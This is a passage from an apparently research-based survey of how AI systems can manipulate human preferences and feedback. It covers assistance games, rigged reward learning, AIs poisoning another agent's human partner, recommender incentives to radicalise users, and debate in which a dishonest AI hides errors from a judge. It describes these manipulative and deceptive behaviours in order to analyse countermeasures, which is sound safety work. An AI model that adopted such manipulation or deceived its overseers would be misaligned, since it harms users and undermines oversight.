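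It considers simple preferences, such as a mild dislike of heroin, and also conditional ones. A person might strongly want heroin if someone has forced it on them, but mildly want to avoid it otherwise. These are the values of the AI's two options under three of its hypotheses:

| What the person wants | Force heroin | Leave them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly dislikes heroin | −2 | 2 |
| Mildly dislikes heroin | −1 | 1 |
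| Strongly wants it if forced, mildly avoids it otherwise | 2 | 1 |

At first, the AI gives each of the two dislikes a probability of 0.45. Together they contribute 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) = −1.35 to the expected value of forcing heroin, and +1.35 to the expected value of leaving the person alone. The remaining hypotheses have a total probability of 0.1, and every option is worth between −2 and 2, so they can change either expected value by at most 0.2. The AI therefore leaves the person alone.

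The AI then learns exactly how people react to heroin. Someone who simply disliked heroin would not rationally seek more after an injection, so only the conditional preference fits both reactions. Forcing heroin on the person is now worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1, so the AI forces it on them, which is a worse decision than it would have made knowing less about human behaviour.

In the AI's model, the person's preferences haven't changed. The person always had the conditional preference, and the AI created the condition under which it could best satisfy that preference. Fixing θ doesn't prevent manipulation if θ can include what the person would want after being manipulated.

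The AI would behave better if it assumed that heroin makes everyone seek more, whatever they wanted before. It would then learn nothing about the person's preferences from the craving, and would infer mainly a mild dislike from their mild avoidance. But this is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, which the AI can't learn from observation alone.

It also isn't obvious which assumption to make. If somebody gives you one sock and you start looking for another, your behaviour has the same structure as the heroin user's, and in the sock case the conditional preference is the right explanation.

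### An AI that can decode what it distorts

In their Example 26, Carey and Everitt describe an AI that can manipulate what a person says without changing what they want. An operator has one of three equally likely preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the AI tries to choose the action with the same number. If the AI leaves the operator alone, they report their preference accurately. If it manipulates them, they report the next number up, with 2 becoming 0. An AI that knows this can reverse the shift to recover the true preference, so it loses no information by manipulating them.

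The AI also considers another kind of operator, who reacts differently to manipulation. (*Human Control* describes this operator as always accurate, but its optimal policy for the AI works only if manipulation raises the report by two.) An AI that manipulates therefore has to guess which correction to apply.

If the AI guesses correctly, its expected utility is more than 2/3. If it guesses wrongly, its expected utility is −2/3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. An AI that leaves the operator alone and follows their report gets 2/3 with either kind of operator.

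Carey and Everitt write that the AI manipulates if it gives one kind of operator a greater probability than the other. Going by their figures, it would seem to need much more confidence than that. If successful manipulation were worth 0.7, for instance, the AI would do better by manipulating than by following an honest report only when it was about 98 percent sure which kind of operator it had. But an AI can be that confident and still be wrong, and the operator has no way to overrule it under the rules of the game.

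With several AIs, even correct beliefs about the operator are not enough to ensure that they act on the operator's preference. Suppose two AIs each raise the report by one, and each corrects only for its own influence. An operator who wants action 0 reports 2, so both AIs subtract one and choose action 1. A third AI that makes no correction chooses action 2. None of the three chooses action 0, even though the operator's preference never changed.

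### Rewards that the AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ itself change. In their model, the rule for what happens next is:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The AI's action a now affects the person's next state of mind, θ′, as well as the next state of the world, s′. The state of mind θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another, and the designer has to choose which one to judge by.

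In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate being shown them at −100 beforehand, but rates it at +100 afterwards. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state of mind. Suppose the AI can act ten times, Bob starts out uninfluenced, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Whose ratings count | Showing conspiracy theories ten times | What the AI does |
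|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start (initial reward) | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | Nothing |
| Bob's at each moment (real-time reward) | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Influences him |
| Bob's at the end (final reward) | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Influences him |

Real-time reward makes the influence worthwhile from the third step onwards, once Bob's later enthusiasm outweighs his initial objection. Final reward does so even if the AI can act only once. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about real-time reward, for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot go back after changing. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change the person if this allows a higher average reward per step than leaving them alone.

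Initial reward gives a sensible answer here, but only because Bob starts out uninfluenced. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would try to keep him one. If he stopped believing the conspiracy theories, it would convert him again, against his wishes at the time.

An AI that optimizes a person's initial reward can also push them away from their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. The AI encourages him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

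These objectives resemble ones already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Learning a model of someone's preferences once and then optimising it is closer to initial reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them.

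Carroll and colleagues consider five more objectives:

- Natural shifts reward uses the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the AI. It can still reward influence if those preferences favour it, as in Derek's case.
- Constrained real-time reward uses the person's ratings at each moment but forbids the AI to alter how their preferences develop. In most of the examples, this permits only inaction.
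- Myopic reward ignores the future. It still favours influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait.
- Privileged reward uses one reward function that somebody has chosen as the correct one. It works if they chose well, but the model offers no help with choosing.
- ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. Among those, it picks one that no other policy can improve on for one version without making it worse for another. For Bob, only inaction qualifies.

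They find that all eight objectives either lead to undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The difficulty remains even though they assume that the AI already knows every possible θ and how each one changes, so better measurement of preferences would not remove it.

The model also offers less protection when a second AI is influencing the person. Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence against what would have happened if that AI had done nothing. This is a single-decision counterfactual, so it misses influence that has redundant causes. For example, a video app and a shopping app might both show Bob conspiracy theories, when either would convert him at the same moment without the other's help. By this definition neither app has influenced him, so constrained real-time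 reward would allow both to continue.

### When people mislead the AI

When an assistance game includes several people, they may want different things from the same AI. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, an AI acts for N people, each with a private reward function. The AI tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, such as the sum, while each person cares only about their own. The players no longer share a reward, so a person may gain by misleading the AI.

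Suppose two people share an office whose heating system learns from how each of them sets the thermostat, then holds the temperature at the average. One wants 22 degrees and the other 18. If both are honest, they get 20. If the first person instead sets it to 26 while the system is learning, the average is 22, which is what that person wants.

The paper uses a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show how hard this is to prevent. It looks for rules under which each person has a best strategy whatever the others do. When people care mostly about the AI's later behaviour and little about the learning phase, the only deterministic rules that qualify either restrict the AI to two possible outcomes or let a single person decide. Allowing the AI to randomise adds only mixtures of similarly limited rules.

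In one experiment, two simulated people demonstrated routes on a 5-by-6 grid, and an AI used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning to infer a single reward function from their combined demonstrations. When the two had fairly similar preferences, the first person did best by demonstrating their favourite route. When the second person cared only about a feature of the grid that the first was indifferent to, the best demonstration the researchers could find for the first person was a different route.

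Giving a misleading demonstration harms a person who has to live with the result. The person who wants 22 degrees must sit in a 26-degree office while the system is learning. If each degree of discomfort is equally bad, they lose 4 units a day during learning to gain 2 units a day afterwards. They benefit from lying only if the system runs afterwards for more than twice as long as it spent learning. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* uses this effect in a setting where people take turns choosing the AI's actions and receive the rewards of their choices immediately. This arrangement leaves fewer situations in which someone benefits from misrepresenting their preferences.

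But this gives little protection against a manipulator, because the discomfort of a hot office falls on the person being manipulated. If the shopping app sold fans, it could increase its sales by persuading someone to ask for 26 degrees.

### When AIs interfere with each other's evidence

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) studies AIs that interfere with people to affect other AIs. Ward's example has two pairs, each with a person and an AI that share a reward. During a pandemic, each person states which of two vaccines they prefer, and the AIs then decide what to produce. Everyone can see what everyone else does, but only the people know their own preferences.

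One AI, the manipulator, can poison the person paired with the other AI so that they give no feedback. It does this to change what the other AI learns, and therefore which vaccines that AI produces, rather than to harm the person. Poisoning is cruder than persuasion, but it corrupts the other AI's evidence in the same way.

Ward proposes the Shared Value Prior, an assumption built into each AI that all people have similar reward functions. The manipulator can then use the other person's feedback to learn something about what its own person wants, so it has a reason not to interfere with that feedback. In general, an AI will interfere if changing someone's action is worth more to it than seeing what the action would have been. The prior increases the value of seeing the uninfluenced action.

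Some invented numbers illustrate when this works. Suppose that producing the right vaccine for its own person is worth 10 to the manipulator, and that silencing the other person is worth 2. If listening to the other person would raise the manipulator's chance of choosing correctly from 60 to 90 percent, listening is worth 3, which is more than silencing them, so the manipulator leaves them alone. Later, the manipulator has learned enough from its own person to be 95 percent sure of the right choice. Listening would now raise its chance only to 96 percent, which is worth 0.1, less than silencing the other person, so it uses the poison.

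Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised this objection in a comment on the post. He called the prior a temporary solution at best, and was wary of giving an AI a potentially false assumption for a benefit that wouldn't last. Ward, who had already listed the problem, replied that he wasn't sure he endorsed the prior but thought it was the right type of solution. He suggested keeping the AI uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing. He also warned that an AI could treat the other person as an "information pump" and interrogate them, or make threats to see how they respond.

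Ward says that falsely assuming people share the same values could cause failures of cooperation. The assumption could also make an AI worse at serving its own person. Suppose an AI starts out undecided between the two vaccines and treats each person's statement as 80 percent reliable evidence of what its own person wants. Its own person asks for the first vaccine and the other person asks for the second. The two statements cancel out, leaving the AI at 50 percent when it should be 80 percent sure that its person wants the first. If the AI can abandon the assumption after enough disagreement, it will learn correctly, but it will also lose its reason to protect the other person's feedback just when the two people's interests conflict.

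The prior is also risky when a third party is manipulating people. If an advertiser has made a hundred people enthusiastic about paperclips, an AI with this prior would count their enthusiasm as evidence about the preferences of another person, who may never have seen the advertisement.

Ward also generalises the problem that the two converting advertisements caused for the assistant. He proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and the behaviour it chooses doesn't depend on what the person originally wanted, then observing the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their original preferences.

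He adds that manipulation need not happen, as long as the observer can't tell whether it has. That seems too strong. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone has always liked paperclips, and a 50 percent chance that a manipulator has made them act as if they do. If the person acts as if they like paperclips, the probability that they always have rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46 percent. If manipulation were 90 percent likely, it would rise only to about 32 percent. The evidence gets weaker as manipulation becomes more likely, but it disappears only when manipulation is certain.

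Ward identifies a way to recover some information about a person's original preferences. Some people may be easier to influence than others, and an observer who knows this can learn from the manipulator's actions. If it takes ten advertisements to persuade someone who dislikes paperclips to want them, but only one to persuade someone who is indifferent, then the number of advertisements is a clue to what the person originally wanted.

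### What the newest algorithms guarantee

Assistance games are very hard to solve because the AI has to plan over everything it might come to believe about θ, and for years this was a practical obstacle. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), AssistanceZero, an algorithm that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2025, performed well in experiments. But it came without a proof that it learns to play optimally. Two papers from 2026 offer proofs for restricted versions of the game.

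Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve games in which one action by the person can reveal their goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person may want both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. If they want both at the side, they will place theirs there. If they want one of each, they could start with either. An ordinary learner that sees a block at the side therefore updates its belief b in the first goal to:

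2b / (1 + b)

If b starts at 20 percent, it rises only to 33 percent, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the person placed their block on top instead, that wouldn't help, because the robot would then put its own at the side. Whenever b starts below one third, nothing the person does can get them the structure they want.

The improved robot assumes that the person chooses actions to signal their goal. Someone who wanted one of each would have sent a clearer signal by putting their block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that both belong there. It becomes certain after one action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is optimal when every goal has its own signal and sending it has no downside for the person. They call the robot corrigible because the person can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed beforehand.

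That is useful as long as the person's actions reflect their own preferences. If another AI talks them into placing the block at the side, the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal, while the ordinary learner would have stayed somewhat uncertain.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game that lasts for T rounds and allow the person's preferences to change from one round to the next. They measure performance by regret, which compares the reward the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

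regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward earned)

Here α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the players aim for about 63 percent of the best possible reward. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. With their algorithms, regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to about √T. Both results require the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, which real people are unlikely to do.

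The guarantees also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. Preferences may change over time, but not in response to anything that happens during play. Manipulation breaks this condition because what the person wants in one round depends on what an AI did in an earlier one. The positive results don't carry over to manipulation, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report a proof that learning optimal assistance in that case faces fundamental limits.

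Low regret would not be very reassuring in that case anyway. Suppose an assistant converts Bob in the first of 1,000 rounds, earning 0, and then earns the maximum of 1 in every later round by showing him conspiracy theories, for a total of 999. The best fixed pair of policies, judged on the same sequence of preferences, could collect at most 1,000. The assistant's regret is therefore at most 1, which is almost perfect, even when measured against the full reward instead of 63 percent of it. Regret takes Bob's preferences in each round as given, including the ones the assistant caused. The sum of his ratings in each round is the same real-time reward that favoured converting him in Carroll and colleagues' model.

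If another AI manipulates the person, the guarantee depends on whether that AI reacts to earlier play. Suppose a shopping app will change Bob's preferences in round 500 whatever anyone does. The sequence of his preferences is then fixed in advance, so the guarantee still applies, but it only ensures that the assistant will learn to serve his new preferences about as well as it served his old ones. If the app watches the assistant and steps in when Bob starts to lose interest, his preferences depend on earlier play and the guarantee no longer applies.

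## Removing an AI's incentive to change preferences

Another way to discourage manipulation is to change an AI's objective so that it gains nothing by changing what a person wants. Every such design needs a baseline, a course of events in which the AI has not influenced the person. Researchers have developed several of these designs for a single AI. Most of the baselines take other AIs' behaviour as given, so they can already include manipulation by a second AI.

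### Goals the AI cannot steer

An AI that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues illustrate this in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easier and brings a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor brings 1.

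Suppose a child will adopt whichever career goal a parent names, and knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father will say "doctor". The child can then choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the AI's actions affect which goal it should expect to end up with. A riggable process can make an AI act against every goal it is considering. For example, suppose the child expects 10 points if the goal is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". If asking the mother lost the child one point under either goal, the child would still ask her, because 9 points is more than 1.

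In an unriggable process, the AI's actions do not change the goal it expects on average, but the AI can still manipulate the process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change the goal to the other side winning. Whether or not it does, the goal has a 50 percent chance of being a win for white and a 50 percent chance of being a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The AI will still reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

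The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the world settle the goal and the AI can only discover them:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a possible reward function, h is the history of what the AI has done and seen, and the sum runs over every environment μ the AI might be in. The history can change the AI's beliefs about its environment, but not which goal belongs to which environment. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents always agree, because either parent's answer then reveals what both think. The AI tries to maximise the expected value of Σ P(R | h) × R(h), its reward averaged over the goals it considers possible.

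Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a designer tells an AI to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can write its own and put it in the envelope. If the instruction refers instead to what would have been in the envelope had nobody turned the AI on, tampering with the real envelope achieves nothing. In general, the designer chooses a default policy π₀ and gives the AI the goal it would have learned by following that policy:

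P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The sum is now over histories, and the baseline is the course of events under π₀.

The researchers tested this on a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to visit the mother, so the counterfactual learner's goal was whatever she would have said. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor", and the learners had this information. The counterfactual learner went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The ordinary learner avoided both parents and went to the money, because it treated the two goals as equally likely until it asked a parent. This was worth 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the parents' actual wishes.

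This protection makes mistakes harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Clicks predicted from original opinions

A social media recommender can gain clicks by changing its users' opinions, for instance if angry people click more predictably. One can detect such incentives with a causal influence diagram, which shows an AI's decision, its reward and the other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. For the recommender, one path through the diagram is:

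posts → user's opinions → clicks

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an AI as having an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if its expected reward would change if its decision affected X differently while everything else stayed the same. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to the reward through X. The recommender's diagram has such a path through the user's opinions.

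Nobody can stop posts from affecting opinions, but a designer can remove the second arrow. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions:

Ordinary objective: maximise E[clicks(posts, influenced opinions)]
Redesigned objective: maximise E[predicted clicks(posts, original opinions)]

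The baseline is the user's opinions before the recommender's posts affected them. Suppose a user clicks on 50 percent of the gardening posts she sees and 30 percent of the posts about a celebrity feud, but seeing one feud post raises her click rate on later ones to 90 percent. Ten gardening posts would get 5 clicks on average, and ten feud posts would get 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4, so an ordinary recommender shows her the feud posts. The redesigned recommender evaluates the feud posts at her original 30 percent rate, which gives only 10 × 0.3 = 3 clicks, so it shows her the gardening posts.

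This change also removes intention in one technical sense. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an AI can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path from its decision to its reward passes through that outcome. If manipulation has to be intentional, the redesigned recommender is not manipulating its users even when their opinions change.

The click model must not include the effect of earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on people who have each seen a single post, or assuming that seeing one post doesn't affect how someone responds to another. The first option discards most of the data a real recommender collects, and the assumption in the second is false in the feud example.

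They also warn that removing an incentive achieves little if another variable can act as a proxy for the protected one. Feud posts might teach the user who the celebrities are and also make her care about them. If these two changes always occur together, the model can't separate their effects on clicks. It might attribute the extra clicks to her knowledge, which the designer didn't protect, and the recommender would go back to showing her feud posts.

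### Ignoring reward gained through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise both designs. They separate the delicate parts of the world from the rest. A delicate part is one for which it is hard to specify a good reward and easy to do harm on purpose, and a user's preferences are their main example. The AI then maximises:

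U(a, Z(a₀))

Here a is the action the AI is considering, a₀ is a default action, and Z(a₀) is how the delicate part would have developed under the default. The AI gets credit for everything its action achieves, except for effects that pass through Z. This objective is path-specific because it counts only some of the causal paths from action to reward.

In the simplest example, a robot's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way brings a reward of 1 and the short way brings 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The person's position is the delicate part of the state, so a robot with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay put whatever it does. Under that assumption pushing gains it nothing, so it goes the long way.

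Farquhar and colleagues offer three baselines. The designer can predict how preferences would develop if the AI followed a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold them at their present value. The envelope that someone would have filled without the AI is an example of the first, and a frozen model of a user's preferences is an example of the last. Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy the most principled choice if the designer can simulate the whole system well enough. Experiments alone generally can't reveal path-specific effects over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or extra assumptions.

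### Influence without an incentive

An AI with no incentive to change someone's preferences may change them anyway. The diagram for the redesigned recommender still has an arrow from posts to opinions, and Everitt and colleagues say that their concept of an incentive excludes side effects.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. Stability seems hard to prove, though a single example can disprove it.

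The paper's own recommender simulation turned out to be unstable. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random. An accurate recommender keeps returning to the topics a user likes, which strengthens those tastes even if it has no incentive to strengthen them.

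An AI with no incentive to change a person's preferences can still change them harmfully as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user whose present views make them most interested in content that would radicalise them. A recommender that judges content by the user's present preferences would show it, because the user would enjoy it now.

A path-specific objective also doesn't stop an AI from exploiting changes after they happen. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the robot a 10 percent chance of a random move at each step, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short way. They consider this acceptable in many cases, since the robot is adapting to its circumstances. Similarly, a recommender that accidentally made someone angry would then show them more of what angry people click on.

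### Penalising the shift itself

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, make the objective depend on how far preferences have moved. Their recommender maximises the total over time of:

E[r(current) + ν₁ × r(initial) + ν₂ × r(natural)]

Each r measures how much the user would value the item they chose under one of three versions of their preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and the "natural" ones they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the initial and natural preferences count. In the experiments, all three terms counted equally.

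A recommender with this objective loses reward when users drift towards things their baseline selves wouldn't value, even if it had no reason to cause the drift. This gives it a reason to keep people near the baseline. The designs of Farquhar and Everitt avoid creating this incentive. Carroll and colleagues combine several measures partly because they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. Their two baselines are preference shifts they somewhat trust, and they accept that the penalty will also apply to some harmless changes.

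The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. At each step, a user chose an item, and their preferences then shifted towards ones that the content they expected to see would satisfy more easily. The researchers made users' choices more predictable when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could increase engagement by steering preferences there.

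The table gives the average totals over each interaction, for recommenders trained and judged with access to the users' true behaviour.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
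| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty achieved the most engagement, but what its users ended up choosing had almost no value by their initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30 percent and users stayed much closer to both baselines. The penalised recommender's higher sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was trained to maximise that sum.

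A real company can't directly observe its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on records of what the simulated users had seen and chosen. A penalised recommender trained on this model scored 15.52 by the users' true preferences, while one trained without the penalty scored 3.36. The model estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, which made a manipulative recommender look safer than it was, but it still ranked the two correctly. Carroll and colleagues caution that real people's preferences probably change in more complex ways. They also built the simulation to reward manipulation, which not every real service necessarily does.

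### A second AI in the baseline

Now suppose a recommender follows one of these designs, while a shopping app turns the user into a paperclip enthusiast whatever the recommender does.

If the recommender takes its goal from the counterfactual envelope, its goal is whatever the user would have written had nobody turned the recommender on. The shopping app, which is part of the environment μ in the formula, would still have been running, so the user would have written "paperclips". The process is uninfluenceable for the recommender, but another AI has chosen its goal. The same could happen on the grid. If a second AI persuaded the mother to say "banker" when she would have said "doctor", the counterfactual learner would go straight to the money. It would earn 9.9 by the reward it had learned, but −0.1 by her original view.

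Predicting clicks from original opinions has a similar weakness, since "original" means before this recommender's posts. If the shopping app's advertisement came first, the model of the user's original opinions will include her love of paperclips. Training on people who have seen only one post doesn't help, because they may all have used the shopping app. A model built before the advertisement wouldn't be affected by it, but would also leave out anything the user has learned since.

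With a path-specific objective, the first robot's behavior depends on its baseline. Suppose a second robot is about to push the person into the river. If the baseline sets a default policy only for the first robot, the person still ends up in the river in that baseline, so the first robot can wait a turn and take the short way for a reward of 10. It gains nothing by pushing the person or getting the other robot to do it, but its plan relies on the push. If the baseline is the person's present position, the first robot takes the long way unless the push has already happened.

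The penalty on preference shifts can even reward a recommender for joining in. Suppose an enthusiast values paperclip content at 1 and ordinary content at 0, while the user's original preferences value them at 0 and 0.8. Paperclip content from the recommender converts the user, but random or ordinary content doesn't. Adding the values by current, initial and natural preferences, in that order, gives these invented scores:

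| Situation | Paperclip content | Ordinary content |
|---|---|---|
| The shopping app is harmless | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 |
| The shopping app converts the user, and the baseline changes only the recommender | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |
| The shopping app converts the user, and the baseline changes both | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |

In the second row, the user becomes a paperclip enthusiast even if the recommender shows items at random. This change therefore counts as a natural shift, and the penalty falls mainly on ordinary content.

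Giving both apps the penalty doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose each app can convert the user on its own, and each uses a baseline that changes only its own behaviour. If both are already promoting paperclips, each scores 2 by continuing and 0.8 if it alone stops, so neither has a reason to stop, even though each would score 2.4 if both stopped.

### Changing every AI in the baseline

Several of these baselines describe what would happen by default, if the AI did nothing or nobody had turned it on. ARC didn't treat the default as special, because other adversaries may be manipulating people by default, as the shopping app does here.

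A joint baseline would replace the policies of all the relevant AIs. In the notation of the path-specific objective, Z(a₀) becomes Z(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ), the preferences the person would have developed if each of the n AIs had followed a default policy chosen for it. The last row of the table shows that the recommender then scores more with ordinary content even while the shopping app keeps converting people.

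The designer would have to identify the other AIs and choose a default for each. Random recommendations are a poor neutral default, since they changed preferences in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, and random behaviour by many AIs makes accidental conversions more likely. The designer would also have to predict what people would be like if all the AIs followed their defaults at once. A model like Carroll and colleagues' learns from the items one recommender showed and the choices users made. If another app changed those users, the data wouldn't record its influence, and the model would probably treat the change as part of how people naturally develop.

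Companies could work together to collect some of the missing evidence. If one company switches off its recommender for a random group of users, it learns what effect that recommender has while other companies' systems keep running. If several companies switched theirs off for the same group, they could see how people develop without any of those recommenders. This would only give an average for the group, so the designer would still have to estimate what a particular person would have wanted.

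Preferences recorded in the past can also be a flawed baseline, because another AI may already have influenced them. In the last row of the table, the initial preferences date from before the shopping app's advertisement. If the user joined the recommender after seeing the advertisement, her "initial" preferences already favour paperclips. Paperclip content then scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and ordinary content scores 0 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, so the recommender promotes paperclips despite the joint baseline. A snapshot from before any AI had influenced her would fix this, but it might be badly out of date.

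Even when the joint baseline works, it can't undo the shopping app's effect on the person's preferences. She now wants paperclips, but the recommender shows her ordinary content. It may therefore act against her present wishes, as may an AI that follows Bob's initial reward.

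## Debate and competition between AI advisors

The designs described so far try to remove an AI's reason to manipulate people. Another approach is to leave AIs free to persuade people and rely on rival AIs to expose manipulation. If a video app promotes paperclips, a rival app that earns nothing from paperclips might warn the viewer. The rival's choice depends on what it stands to gain, and the warning helps only if the viewer can check it. It also matters whether the apps can change only what the viewer believes or also what the viewer wants.

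### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using this kind of rivalry to train AIs on questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided. The procedure is:

1. Two AIs receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most useful true things.
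5. One AI's win is the other's loss.

Developers train both AIs to win, usually by having a model debate a copy of itself. After training, they can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, which should be one it could defend.

Suppose a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second points out that an express service takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would involve an enormous number of arguments, but the debate follows a single line of argument, and the traveller only has to judge its final point.

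The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI that lies gives its opponent a way to win, so both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

Debate could let a weak judge settle a hard mathematical question. Suppose an AI claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge asks it to split the total between the numbers below 500 and the rest. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, and an opposing AI says which. The first AI then has to split that figure in the same way. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. More generally, a judge who can do only quick calculations could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

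That result assumes perfect play by AIs with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the AI defending the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. But a dishonest AI may be able to hide an error in an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the faulty step, even though it can tell the conclusion is false.

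Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with these obfuscated arguments. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. The prover then disputes one of those probabilities, and the procedure repeats with that smaller claim. An honest estimator can report that it is unsure about every step, so it doesn't have to find the error. The guarantee holds only if small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

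### What the judge has to be able to do

Irving and colleagues list several ways a human judge could fail. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. A debate follows only one branch of the argument, so an honest AI may rely on a premise that both AIs accept but the judge rejects. The judge must also follow each step, even though some may involve unfamiliar concepts. The AIs must be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute.

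*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also argues that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Even trained judges make errors in statistical reasoning and give too much weight to the first number they hear.

An AI might also try to manipulate the judge directly. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough to manipulate a judge, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. But if a message worked as slowly as ARC's paperclip advertisement, the judge would see nothing wrong with it at the time, even after a warning.

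### What experiments have found

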